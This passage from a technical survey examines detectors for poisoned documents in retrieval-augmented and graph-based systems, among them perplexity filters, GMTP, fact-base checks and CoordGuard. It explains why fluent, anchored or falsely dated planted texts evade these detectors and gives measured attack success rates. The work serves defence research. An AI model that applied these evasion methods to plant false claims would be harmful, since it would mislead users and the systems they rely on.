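Scoring chunks works somewhat better when a false claim sits inside a longer genuine article. In the earlier example, 20 surprising tokens raised a 400-token article's perplexity from 4 to about 4.4. If the same 20 tokens fall within one 100-token chunk, that chunk's perplexity rises to about 6.1. The signal is stronger, but a chunk with an unfamiliar name or a few numbers could easily reach 6.1 too.

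Percentile thresholds make the filter easier to move between collections, but they guarantee some false alarms. A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores flags about 5% of clean passages, so a system that retrieves 50 clean passages for a question will lose two or three of them on average. A lower percentile would catch more planted passages but also discard more clean ones.

The other two steps do not depend on fluency. Wider retrieval can dilute a false document, as it did for PoisonedRAG, though the document still reaches the model. The similarity check may catch several planted passages that repeat one another. MIRAGE plants a single fluent document with no near-copies, which could pass both the perplexity and similarity checks.

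### Testing the words that drive retrieval

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) calculates how strongly each token in a document affects the retriever's similarity score. It then hides the most influential tokens and measures how probable they are under a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. If they are very improbable, GMTP treats the document as suspicious.

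GMTP is well suited to detecting garbled attacks. When an algorithm chooses tokens to raise the similarity score, those tokens strongly affect retrieval but fit badly with their neighbours. GMTP checks exactly those tokens, so a long fluent passage after them cannot dilute the result. To avoid detection, an attacker has to choose tokens that fit their context, which makes the text more like ordinary prose.

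A fluent false document already meets that requirement. If a planted passage states that another firm owned NeoChip before its shares were listed, the words that bring it close to the question are probably "owned", "NeoChip", "shares" and "listed", which all fit the sentence. Copying the question at the top, as PoisonedRAG does, may even help the passage pass the test, because the model can often recover a hidden word from its other appearance.

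GMTP might never test the false owner's name, because the question does not name an owner and the name may therefore contribute little to the similarity score. If GMTP did hide the name, the masked model would probably assign it a low probability, but it would probably do the same for "Quantum Systems". The test measures whether a word fits its context, and the wrong company's name fits as well as the right one.

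Calculating each token's influence through gradients also requires access to the retriever's internals. An operator who runs an open model has that access, but one who buys embeddings from an outside service generally does not.

RAGuard and GMTP are reasonable improvements on a single score for the whole document. But their success against garbled text would not carry over to a document like MIRAGE's, because both methods detect out-of-place wording and a well-written false document may have none.

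### Retrievers also favour predictable text

Fluency can help a false document get retrieved, before any filter is applied. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) reports that retrievers built on pretrained language models tend to give higher relevance scores to documents with lower perplexity. One plausible reason is that their encoders were first trained to predict words, so the vectors may still carry some information about how predictable a text is.

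Suppose two passages are equally relevant to the question about NeoChip. One is an honest but hurried note from a former employee, and the other is a polished false article. The retriever may rank the false article higher because of its style, and the note may drop out of the top five. If the note were still retrieved, a filter that removes high-perplexity text would be more likely to discard it than the article.

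Combining such a retriever with such a filter can therefore increase the attacker's share of what the model reads. If one of five retrieved passages is false and the filter removes the two genuine passages with the highest perplexity, the false passage's share rises from a fifth to a third. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, attacks were generally more successful when a larger share of the passages was false, so the filter could help the attacker even if it identifies all garbled text correctly.

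If retrieved passages tend to have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, testing a filter on planted text and a random sample of clean text will not reproduce the conditions of actual use. The DEJA and ADMIT tests compared planted documents with clean passages that the retriever had returned, which is more realistic.

The preference for predictable text is only a tendency, and an attacker can overcome it. Corpus Poisoning's awkward documents reached the top five in most trials because the attack optimised them for similarity. But when MIRAGE gave more weight to closeness to the questions, its optimiser began to stuff the text with keywords, and the share of retrieved documents that misled the model fell from about 80% to 68%.

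## Tests of conflict with established facts as a detector

A fluent false document can pass a perplexity filter because the filter doesn't compare the document's claims with any facts. A fact-conflict detector does, and its performance depends heavily on whether those facts come from the model's built-in knowledge, the other retrieved documents, or a separate curated fact base. Built-in knowledge requires no extra material but stops at the end of the model's training. The other retrieved documents may be more recent, but an attacker may have written some of them. A curated fact base is harder to tamper with but covers only what its maintainers have added.

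### The model's built-in knowledge

GraphRAG's standard instructions tell the model to leave out information without supporting evidence. Liang and colleagues relaxed these instructions to let the model also use its built-in knowledge, then repeated their GRAGPoison attack. The table shows how far the attack success rate (ASR) fell, along with the effect of leaving the dates out of the planted text.

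| Question set | ASR with standard instructions | Fall when the model may use built-in knowledge | Fall when the planted text has no date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-security | 98.2% | 0.9 points | 32.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 91.1% | 2.1 points | 19.4 points |
| Geography | 81.1% | 2.2 points | 15.8 points |
| Medicine | 83.5% | 5.8 points | 4.9 points |

Allowing the model to use its built-in knowledge barely helped, but the new instructions did not tell it to check the retrieved text. Liang and colleagues left out that instruction because GraphRAG tends to favour its knowledge base over built-in knowledge that the model cannot verify. The test therefore provides little evidence about a system that has to check every claim.

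GRAGPoison gives its false claims dates after the model's training ended. Built-in knowledge helped most on the medical questions, where these dates mattered least, and least on the cyber-security questions, where they mattered most. Four question sets are too few to establish a pattern, but this one makes sense because a model can hardly use its training to reject claims about later events.

In the MIRAGE study, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort biomedical documents into benign and poisoned. It caught every document from the garbled GCG and DIGA attacks, 27.6% of those containing a direct command, 2.6% of those from MIRAGE and 1.1% of those from PoisonedRAG. It never flagged a benign document, and it passed almost everything that read well. Its accuracy on MIRAGE was 51.3%, which Chen and colleagues compare to random guessing, although guessing would have caught about half of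 the poisoned documents.

It may not have known the relevant facts, or it may have judged the documents by their style. Either explanation fits the scores. Chen and colleagues list factual consistency checking as future work, which suggests they did not consider this test a proper trial of it.

The Astute RAG system explicitly compares retrieved text with the model's built-in knowledge. According to *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), it combines the two, groups the documents into consistent and conflicting clusters, and selects the most reliable cluster. Suppose three planted documents name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive and two genuine ones name Sam Altman. Cook would win a simple vote, but the model's own knowledge could lead the system to choose Altman. That knowledge can't help with a question about NeoChip, which the model has never encountered.

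Korn considers Astute RAG effective against naturally occurring misinformation, but left it out of a comparison of systems because the model had probably learned many of the test answers in training. A good score might reflect memory more than skill at weighing evidence. Tests on public question sets could therefore make this kind of check look more effective than it would be on a company's private files.

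This check is weakest where retrieval is most useful, on questions the model can't already answer. Suppose a detector can flag a false claim only when the model can give the true answer, and the model correctly answers 80% of general-knowledge questions but 5% of questions about a company's internal files. The detector can then catch at most 80% of false claims about general knowledge and 5% of those about the files. If a fact has changed since the model was trained, the check can also flag an accurate report and accept an outdated one.

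### Comparing the retrieved documents with one another

The other retrieved documents can supply facts that the model lacks. ReliabilityRAG compares their answers with a separate contradiction detector, but a language model can also weigh the documents itself. Korn tested how much this depends on a system's architecture, meaning how it fetches text and presents it to the model. All four systems in the test used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model:

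- **Plain RAG** puts the top ten passages into one prompt.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model search, reword its search and open particular documents until it decides it has enough evidence.
- **A debate system**, based on an earlier design called MADAM-RAG, gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies answer, read one another's replies and revise their own, and another copy writes the final answer.
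- **A recursive language model (RLM)** takes the 100 best-matching passages and adds every other passage from the same Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 in all. The model writes code to filter and compare them, and calls itself on selected parts.

Korn used 921 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), keeping only those whose top ten genuine passages included at least one labelled as containing the answer. For each question, Korn planted one document, either an ordinary false passage of 80 to 120 words or the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, which opens with the question and calls the true answer outdated. Both supported the same false answer.

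The success rates below cover questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted text.

| System | Clean accuracy | ASR, ordinary false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate system | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| RLM | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Plain RAG, agentic RAG and the RLM were about equally accurate before the attack, so general ability probably doesn't explain why the attack's success rate differed between them. Changing only the system cut CorruptRAG's success rate from 81.9% to 24.4%. Agentic RAG resisted the ordinary false passage about as well as the RLM did, but CorruptRAG's dismissal of the true answer misled it much more often.

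The RLM's advantage may come from comparing passages more carefully or from having far more of them. One planted passage is a tenth of what plain RAG reads but about 1/2,600 of what the RLM has available. Korn argues that the number of passages is not the whole explanation, because the RLM encountered the ordinary false passage more often than the other systems and still resisted it well. This is weak evidence, since the passage was still a tiny part of the material. A direct test would give plain RAG the same passages, but about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once.

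The RLM was also slow, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for agentic RAG and 6.4 for plain RAG.

### Separating wording from retrieval

CorruptRAG could beat an ordinary false passage because the retriever finds it more often or because it is more persuasive. The three systems that search for ten passages at a time retrieved the ordinary passage for about 61.5% of questions and CorruptRAG's text for nearly all. Korn therefore compared the attacks on Q∩, the set of questions for which the system retrieved both texts in their separate runs:

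wording effect = ASR of CorruptRAG on Q∩ − ASR of the ordinary passage on Q∩

retrieval effect = total difference in ASR − wording effect

The total difference covers all 921 questions, including those that a system got wrong without an attack.

| System | Total difference | Wording effect | Retrieval effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RAG | 50.2 points | 32.2 points | 18.0 points |
| Agentic RAG | 34.5 points | 30.2 points | 4.3 points |
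| RLM | 8.4 points | 8.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Debate system | 17.7 points | −1.8 points | 19.5 points |

For plain RAG, agentic RAG and the RLM, most of CorruptRAG's advantage came after retrieval. A filter that only made the planted text harder to find would leave most of that advantage in place whenever the text was still retrieved. For the debate system, the wording effect could easily be zero (95% confidence interval −7.2 to 3.8 points).

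Korn attributes the wording effect to CorruptRAG's attack on the credibility of other sources. That probably explains much of the effect, but CorruptRAG's text also opens with a copy of the question, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this makes a model more likely to follow the passage. Testing an ordinary false passage with the question in front would separate the two possible causes.

The extra searches in agentic RAG did not always make the model more sceptical. When the attack led it to a wrong answer, 63% of its replies repeated phrases such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34% for plain RAG. Korn suggests that repeated searching gives the model more chances to pick up the attacker's wording. The model may also have looked for support for its answer and found the attacker's arguments.

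### Systems that notice a conflict but do not resolve it

Even without an attack, the debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions, in most cases offering several answers without choosing one. Under the CorruptRAG attack, 52.2% of its replies offered several answers and another 19.4% gave none.

This may be because the question filter guaranteed only one passage with the answer. Many of the ten copies may have had an unhelpful passage, so they could disagree even without a planted document. Korn's version also differs from the original, partly because its copies read one another's full replies instead of summaries. The original MADAM-RAG study reported gains of up to 15.8% on tests with misinformation, so the low clean accuracy may not apply to debate systems in general.

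In computing the system's ASR, Korn counts an attack as successful if the reply conveys the false answer and does not give the correct one. The published counts imply that these successes include many replies that gave both answers without choosing between them. The last column below divides the number of replies labelled incorrect by all 921 questions.

| System under CorruptRAG | ASR, all questions | Replies labelled incorrect |
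| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain RAG | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Agentic RAG | 45.9% | 29.3% |
| RLM | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| Debate system | 51.9% | 1.5% |

The attack counted as successful on 478 questions in the debate system, but only 14 of the system's replies were labelled incorrect, so nearly all the other successes must be undecided replies. Agentic RAG and the RLM gave incorrect replies about equally often, so the RLM's lower ASR comes mostly from fewer undecided replies. The RLM's rate of incorrect replies is higher than its ASR because some of those replies gave a wrong answer other than the attacker's. For a user who would check an undecided reply, agentic RAG may be almost as safe as the RLM and much faster.

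The best outcome is a correct answer with a warning about the conflicting source. GPT-5-mini also judged the replies, and under CorruptRAG it put 21.6% of the debate system's replies in this category, 14.9% of agentic RAG's, 12.7% of the RLM's and 7.5% of plain RAG's. Korn checked its judgments against human labels on 384 replies and found that only about 48.5% of the replies it put in this category belonged there. The true rates are therefore probably about half as high, if the judge made this mistake equally often for each system.

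The debate system's rate was already 17% before Korn planted anything. The rise to 21.6% is a poor warning of poisoning, since most of these apparent warnings would appear anyway.

Korn used one small model and one question set. GPT-5-mini also probably learned many NQ answers in training, which could have helped it resist the attacks. The experiment therefore does not show how well these systems would compare conflicting documents on a subject that the model's training did not cover.

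### Asking the same question several times

Liang and colleagues also tried to detect poisoning by looking for inconsistent answers, reasoning that a model given both true and false material might explain its answer differently each time. They raised the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.3 and had GraphRAG answer each question three times from the same retrieved material. Another language model then compared the reasoning in the three replies.

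The check stopped roughly 10% of successful attacks on geography and medicine and was ineffective on cyber-security, where the attack succeeded most often. A strong attack is hard to detect this way because the replies usually agree on the false answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the three replies are independent. If the model gives the false answer 60% of the time, the replies disagree 72% of the time. At 95%, they disagree only 14% of the time, and in almost all other cases all three are wrong.

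Comparing repeated answers shows whether a system's answers are stable, not whether they are right. This check misses the most persuasive documents. It also triples the computation needed to generate an answer, and comparing the replies adds more.

### Checking claims against a curated fact base

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, checked medical text against a knowledge graph outside the model. Their method works in three steps:

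1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims in a passage as triples, such as a drug, a relationship and the disease it treats.
2. An embedding model trained on searches of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, matches the terms to concepts in the graph, so that synonyms count as the same thing.
3. The software looks for the claimed relationship between the matched concepts. It treats a claim that it cannot find as potentially harmful.

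After removing synonyms, Alber and colleagues had a graph of 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. Almost all of its relationships are positive, so statements such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" need separate handling.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical language models, reports that the method caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (recall) and that 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). The review also gives an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 85.7%. The reported recall and precision would give 86.3%, so at least one of the three numbers is slightly off.

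These are the best scores of any fact check described here, but they don't come from a test on retrieved documents. Alber and colleagues put false articles into the data used to train models, then screened what the models wrote. An operator could apply the same steps to each document before adding it to a knowledge base, but the error rates might change considerably.

Long documents could cause many false alarms simply because they contain more claims. Suppose each true claim has a 2% chance of being missing from the graph, and the detector flags a document if any of its claims is missing. It would flag about 10% of genuine passages with five claims and about 45% of genuine documents with 30. Requiring several missing claims before flagging a document would reduce these false alarms, but an attacker could then hide a single false claim among many true ones.

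The method also detects missing support more than contradiction. Alber and colleagues considered rules for recognising incompatible relationships but left them out because somebody would have to write them by hand. The method can therefore flag a true statement as false because the graph lacks it. Their other candidate fact base, a medical reference called UMLS, has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it, and contained only about 11% of the true relationships in their tests. A detector using UMLS would therefore flag most true statements.

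Adding rules for contradiction would help with some claims. For example, a company usually has one chief executive at a time, so two names conflict. But a disease can have many diagnostic tests, so KEPo's false claim about PET scans for rectal cancer need not contradict a graph that lists MRI and colonoscopy. The graph would lack the new relationship, as it would for a genuine new test.

The fact base must also be independent of the attacker. Software built the medical graph from published papers and abstracts, and Yang and colleagues showed that one false abstract could change a drug's ranking in a similarly built graph. A suitable fact base may not exist for a private or specialised collection, an objection Liang and colleagues raise to misinformation detectors that rely on outside sources such as Wikipedia.

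*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises developers and health systems to compare model outputs with biomedical knowledge bases as one of several layers of protection. It also recommends checking where retrieved content came from, which can help when a comparison with known facts does not reveal a false document.

### Genuine updates and false ones

Suppose every record until May names Lena Hart as NeoChip's chief executive, and a document added in June says that Omar Diaz replaced her on 1 June. The document could be true, or an attacker could have planted exactly the same text while Hart still has the job.

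The document conflicts with the old fact identically in both cases. A model trained before June, the older documents and the curated fact base all name Hart. Any detector that uses only this text and these older facts must give the same score in both cases, so its AUC for telling them apart is exactly 0.5.

A vote among the retrieved documents would probably reject the genuine update. Ten articles from before June would name Hart whether or not the change on 1 June happened, so they are not evidence against it. A detector that compares documents therefore needs to check which period each claim refers to, as well as whether the names differ.

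To tell a true report from a false one, an operator needs evidence that is more likely to appear if the change really happened. NeoChip is a listed company, so a filing with the stock exchange could provide it. Suppose that three of every four such reports entering the collection are true, giving odds of 3 to 1. The conflict leaves these odds unchanged because true and false reports both conflict with the old fact. Suppose also that an operator who waits a week finds a matching filing for 95% of true reports and 1% of false ones. The odds after the check are

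filing found: 3 × 0.95/0.01 = 285 to 1 in favour of the report

no filing found: 3 × 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.15 to 1, or about a 13% chance that it is true

The numbers are invented, but they show why a source that the attacker cannot edit is so valuable. News reports would also help, provided they are not copies of one announcement or part of coordinated poisoning. Later events, such as Diaz signing the company's next accounts, would help too, but a system that waits for them will keep naming Hart for a while after a genuine change.

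Liang and colleagues tested giving the model a trust score for each passage based on its source, with 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. On MuSiQue, this lowered GRAGPoison's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%, a much larger drop than letting the model use its built-in knowledge produced.

The researchers assigned these scores themselves and knew which texts they had planted. An operator would have to judge each source without that knowledge, and might give a low score to an honest but unfamiliar website that is the first to report a real change. False text that an attacker added to a trusted page would get that page's high score. Even with the researchers' scores, the attack succeeded on nearly half the questions.

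Simple rules about which source to prefer do not solve the problem either. CorruptRAG, GRAGPoison and KEPo all present the false claim as newer than the true one, so a rule to trust the latest source would help these attacks. Trusting the established fact instead would block genuine updates, one of the main reasons for using retrieval. Until better evidence arrives, a system could report that older records name Hart and that one recent, unconfirmed document names Diaz.

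## Tests of graph linkage and document similarity as detectors

Linkage detectors check for signs of poisoning in two kinds of graph. In a graph of facts, a false claim may have too few connections to the rest. In a graph that links documents with similar meanings, planted texts may have too many connections to one another because they all support the same claim.

### Checking a claim by its paths through a graph of facts

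Ciampaglia and colleagues proposed a path check in 2015, well before graph-based retrieval, using a graph drawn from Wikipedia. The check assumes that the two entities in a true statement are usually linked by other short paths, even when the graph lacks the statement itself. For example, if Quantum Systems owned NeoChip, the two firms would probably also share a director or an address.

A connection through something very common is weak evidence. Thousands of companies connect to the United States, and few of them have owned one another. A simple path score allows for this:

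score = 1 / (1 + Σ log₂ d)

The sum runs over the entities between the two ends of the path, and d is each one's number of connections. If Quantum Systems and NeoChip share a director with four connections, the score is 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. If another firm connects to NeoChip only through the United States, which has about a million connections, the score is 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.05, so a detector would flag the claim that that firm owned NeoChip.

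The score measures how closely two entities are related, so a rival that sued NeoChip would also score well as its supposed owner. In graph-based retrieval, planted text enters the same graph as everything else, so one more false sentence could give the other firm and NeoChip a shared director. If that director has four connections, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.33. A path check is therefore much safer on a graph built without the suspect document.

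### False triples that fit their surroundings

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary poisoned texts form small, disconnected communities in GraphRAG, which is one reason they rank low in its searches. If so, a detector that removes poorly connected claims would mostly catch attacks that GraphRAG already weakens. It would be more useful if it also caught well-connected false claims.

The best measurements of this come from *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that the owner of a valuable knowledge graph add false triples to it, so that anyone who steals a copy gets wrong answers. The owner can filter out the false triples with a secret key, but a thief has to find them with anomaly detectors, which is much the same task that an operator faces after a poisoning attack.

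AURA creates two kinds of falsehood. It uses a link-prediction model, which guesses missing relationships, to generate plausible false edges between existing entities. It also uses a language model to invent new entities, with relationships copied from real entities. AURA then keeps the candidates that change a language model's answers most.

Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to the graph for MetaQA, a standard question set about films, and tried four detectors.

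| Detector | What it examines | False triples caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODDBALL | Unusual statistics, such as an entity's number of connections | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec check | Whether a triple fits the meaning of its surroundings | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Structure and meaning together | 5.5% |
| TransE | How plausible each triple is, judged from the clean graph | 19.8% |

TransE learns a vector for each entity and relation so that the subject's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the object's. A triple is suspicious if that sum is far from the object's vector. Wang and colleagues trained TransE on the original graph, before any false triples were added. A thief would not have that graph, although an operator might have kept a clean copy. Even so, filtering with TransE left four-fifths of the false triples in place. Of the questions the system had originally answered correctly, it got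 94.7% wrong before filtering and 82.3% wrong afterwards.

The falsehoods were harder to detect when the two kinds were mixed. The structural detector caught 20.7% when a language model made all of them, and the meaning-based detector caught 28.7% when the link-prediction model made all of them.

These catch rates may understate how well the detectors would work against ordinary poisoning. The owner can see the whole graph and insert triples directly, whereas most attackers have to write documents and hope the extraction step produces the triples they want. Adding so many false triples may also have changed what counts as normal in the graph. Judging a detector requires knowing both its catch rate and the share of genuine triples it would remove.

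*Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) tests perplexity filtering and a paraphrase defence against changes to the extra structures that a graph system builds for its own use, such as summaries and numerical scores. Both defences missed more than 99% of the changes. (The paper also puts detection below 0.1% throughout, which doesn't match its miss rates.) The false edges joined plausible pairs of entities, the altered summaries were fluent, and a changed score contains no text to check. These tests didn't include a linkage detector, but they do mean that an operator can't rely on text filters to protect the graph.

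### Detectors built for graph-based retrieval

HoG-GRAG is one of the few detectors designed for poisoned graphs. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), it splits a multi-step question into a sequence of smaller ones, checks each step for inconsistencies, and prunes the entities and relationships that seem compromised.

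To answer the question about mitigating Stuxnet, HoG-GRAG would presumably look up which technique Stuxnet uses and then what mitigates that technique. GRAGPoison adds a false technique beside the genuine one, so the first lookup could return two answers. HoG-GRAG would then have to choose which to prune, and GRAGPoison's text gives a reason to prune the genuine one by claiming that Stuxnet switched techniques in 2024. He also describes a protocol that settles conflicts between relationships before they enter the graph, by comparing their timestamps and confidence. That could easily favour the attacker, because GRAGPoison and KEPo both give the false claim the later date.

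The researcher He tested a different graph check on a LightRAG system for British building regulations. The check compares relationships in the graph with a fixed table of values from the official documents, such as minimum stair widths. The tests covered every combination of this check, a filter on retrieved text and a check on the final answer. The three interacted so strongly that He could not isolate what the graph check contributed.

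The experiment by He revealed a problem for any detector that works on documents. The filter withholds text from any document not on a list of approved sources. In one test, He left a legitimate amendment off the list, but its wording still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions where He could measure this. The wording came through the graph's descriptions of entities and relationships, which do not record their source documents. Planted text reached the model the same way. In such a system, an operator who removes a flagged document from the search results would therefore also have to clean or rebuild the parts of the graph that drew on it.

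### What anchoring to true facts does to the signal

KEPo is designed to connect its false claim to facts already in the graph. There appears to be no published test of a linkage detector against it, and none of the defences Chen and colleagues tried examines the graph.

In such a test, a detector that looks for isolated claims would probably miss the false claim in the rectal cancer story, because that claim should attach to several well-connected entities. A path check would find a short path because the attacker wrote one. Detectors also caught few of AURA's triples, which supports this prediction, although AURA inserted them by a different method.

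KEPo's anchoring does leave one trace, because all the links between the true and false parts of the story come from a single document. A detector could ignore every relationship found only in the suspect document and check which connections remain. The invented "2024 International Oncology Report" would lose all its connections. PET scans might keep some, since cancer guidelines elsewhere in the knowledge base may well mention them. But a genuine discovery also starts with a single source and would fail the same test. The system would also have to record which document each relationship came from, and the descriptions in He's LightRAG system lacked that information.

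The closest measured parallel is *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), which uses a graph of texts to detect attacks in which each planted document is true but the combination suggests something false. For example, one document might report that NeoChip has an office in a certain town, and another that the town is known for fraud. TopoGuard flags sets of retrieved texts that nearly split into two unrelated groups.

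In the main tests, TopoGuard takes three sentences from each of two documents and links each sentence to the four most similar ones, weighting each link by similarity. It then calculates λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the graph is connected. λ₂ is zero when the graph has two separate parts and small when only weak links join them. The recommended version also counts the names that the documents share, which makes up 60% of the score.

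On HotpotQA, this version had an AUC of 0.952 but caught only 32.6% of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of clean sets. On MuSiQue, where genuine questions connect more distant subjects, the AUC was 0.808 and it caught 5.6% of attacks.

Dahal and Xiong then let the attacker choose the second document from the 256 most similar to the first. On HotpotQA, the catch rate fell from 33.0% to 1.4%, hardly better than flagging sets at random. KEPo's anchoring similarly puts the false claim among the genuine material in a graph of facts, instead of beside it. Dahal and Xiong also say that PoisonedRAG's passages are inside the genuine cluster, where TopoGuard has no signal to detect.

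### How CoordGuard finds texts that are too much alike

Planted texts that sit close to genuine ones may still sit suspiciously close to one another. CoordGuard, the detector that Li and colleagues designed, looks for this among the passages retrieved for a question:

1. An embedding model gives the question and each passage a vector. CoordGuard calculates s_i, the similarity of passage i to the question, and S_ij, the similarity of passages i and j to each other.
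2. It weights each pair by the passage that is less relevant to the question: W_ij = S_ij × min(s_i, s_j). Two passages that resemble each other but have little to do with the question get a low value.
3. It subtracts the median of these values from each one and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. This shows which pairs stand out in this particular set.
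4. It links every pair whose result is above 1. Passages that connect to one another, directly or through others, form a group. A passage with no links is not a group.
5. It scores each group by multiplying the average similarity of its pairs, the average similarity of its passages to the question, and log(1 + the number of passages).

In always-filter mode, CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group whenever any group exists. In gated mode, it removes that group only if its score is above a threshold that the operator sets from the scores of clean questions. Neither mode needs examples of poisoned text.

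Suppose a system retrieves five passages about who owned NeoChip. A, B and C are planted and name the wrong firm, while D and E are genuine. The planted passages each have a similarity of 0.90 to the question, D has 0.80 and E has 0.70.

| Pair | Similarity of the pair | Weaker similarity to the question | Weighted value | After step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B, A–C and B–C (each) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 4.5 |
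| A–D | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| B–D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.7 |
| A–E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 |
| B–E | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | −1.3 |
| C–E | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −2.5 |
| D–E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 |

The median weighted value is 0.56 and the median absolute deviation is 0.055. After step 3, only the three pairs of planted passages are above 1, so A, B and C form the only group. The group's score is 0.90 × 0.90 × log 4, or about 1.12. The always-filter mode removes all three planted passages and leaves the model with D and E. The gated mode does the same with a threshold of 1.0, but keeps all five passages with a threshold of 1.2.

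This calculation doesn't depend on which documents are accurate about NeoChip, so CoordGuard would also remove A, B and C if they were honest reports of the same purchase with the same similarities.

### What CoordGuard gains and costs

Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard in their four NQ runs, again planting three passages per question and retrieving five. The answering model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also reran several earlier defences in the same setup. TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages and can then weigh them against the model's built-in knowledge, and BiRD checks whether rankings made in two directions are consistent. The attack success rate (ASR) below covers only questions where at least one planted passage reached the top five.

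| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG (identical here) | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 29.9% | 31.3% |
| TrustRAG, with built-in knowledge | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| BiRD | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering, e5 embeddings | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering, Contriever embeddings | 25.4% | 21.1% |
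| CoordGuard, gated, Contriever embeddings | 31.5% | 33.1% |

Always filtering with e5 gives the lowest ASR, but it loses about four in ten of the system's correct answers when nobody is attacking. The same model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. Always filtering keeps only about a fifth of the accuracy that retrieval adds to that baseline, while the gated mode keeps about nine-tenths.

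The always-filter mode barely distinguishes attacked questions from clean ones, since it removes passages for 92% of attacked questions and 90% of clean ones. It still lowers the ASR because it picks the right passages to remove. When Li and colleagues removed the same number at random, the ASR was 46.9%, compared with 13.8% for CoordGuard on the same questions. CoordGuard removed every planted passage in 73% of attacks. Filters that looked for irrelevant passages did so in only 8%, and filters that looked for isolated passages in 17%, because planted passages are relevant and not isolated.

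The gated mode has to decide whether a question is under attack, which is harder. CoordGuard's score distinguished attacked questions from clean ones with an AUC of 0.657 to 0.740 across seven embedding models. With a threshold at which it acted on about 10% of clean questions, the e5 version acted on 51% of attacked ones, and the ASR was 32.5%. The table uses a looser threshold, at which CoordGuard acts on about 20% of clean questions. Raising the threshold so that it acted on only 5% of clean questions brought clean accuracy back to 33.0%, but the ASR rose to 44.4%.

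Filtering can lower the attack success rate (ASR) without giving users the right answer. On questions where the undefended system gave the attacker's answer, a system that always filtered gave the correct answer 21.0% of the time, the attacker's answer 12.2% of the time, and some third answer 60.8% of the time.

Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%. That result is optimistic because the lower ranks in this test could not contain planted text. When Li and colleagues put the removed passages back into the pool of replacements, the attack succeeded 75.9% of the time.

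### Keeping or removing the most coherent group

SeCon-RAG, another defence that Li and colleagues reran, splits the retrieved passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. In the NeoChip example, the planted passages A, B and C have an average similarity of 0.90 to one another, while the genuine passages D and E have 0.80. SeCon-RAG would therefore probably discard the genuine passages and keep the planted ones, which CoordGuard would find and remove.

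Li and colleagues compared these rules in a single run with 977 questions. The ASR was 40.7% for SeCon-RAG, 24.5% for GRADA and 15.3% for CoordGuard. GRADA ranks passages by how well they connect to others in a similarity graph. When it also considered similarity to the question, its ASR rose to as much as 35.2%, because planted passages are usually very close to the question. Li and colleagues describe GHP as a later attempt to harden this kind of ranking against planted text that matches the question well, but they did not rerun it.

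Whether to keep or remove the most coherent group depends on how many retrieved passages are planted, which the operator doesn't know. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG rely on the largest group of passages that agree. Attacks on them succeeded 22.8% of the time when one of the top five passages was planted, 51.9% when two were, and 59.1% when three were.

Retrieving more passages changes this. In a run with 20 retrieved passages and three planted ones, the attack success rate was 51.7% with no defence, 20.5% with RobustRAG and 10.3% with CoordGuard. However, CoordGuard removed an average of 15.8 of the 20 passages, and clean accuracy fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

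Li and colleagues reran the other defences themselves, and they designed CoordGuard for the situation tested, in which three coordinated passages compete for five places. The comparison is good evidence about that situation, but it does not show that CoordGuard is better in general, and they say they do not claim this.

### A lone planted document

CoordGuard should be weak against a single planted passage because there are no others to group it with. Li and colleagues measured this by changing only the number of planted passages, keeping the question and the genuine passages the same.

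| Planted passages retrieved | ASR, no defence | ASR, CoordGuard always filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.4% | Not given |
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

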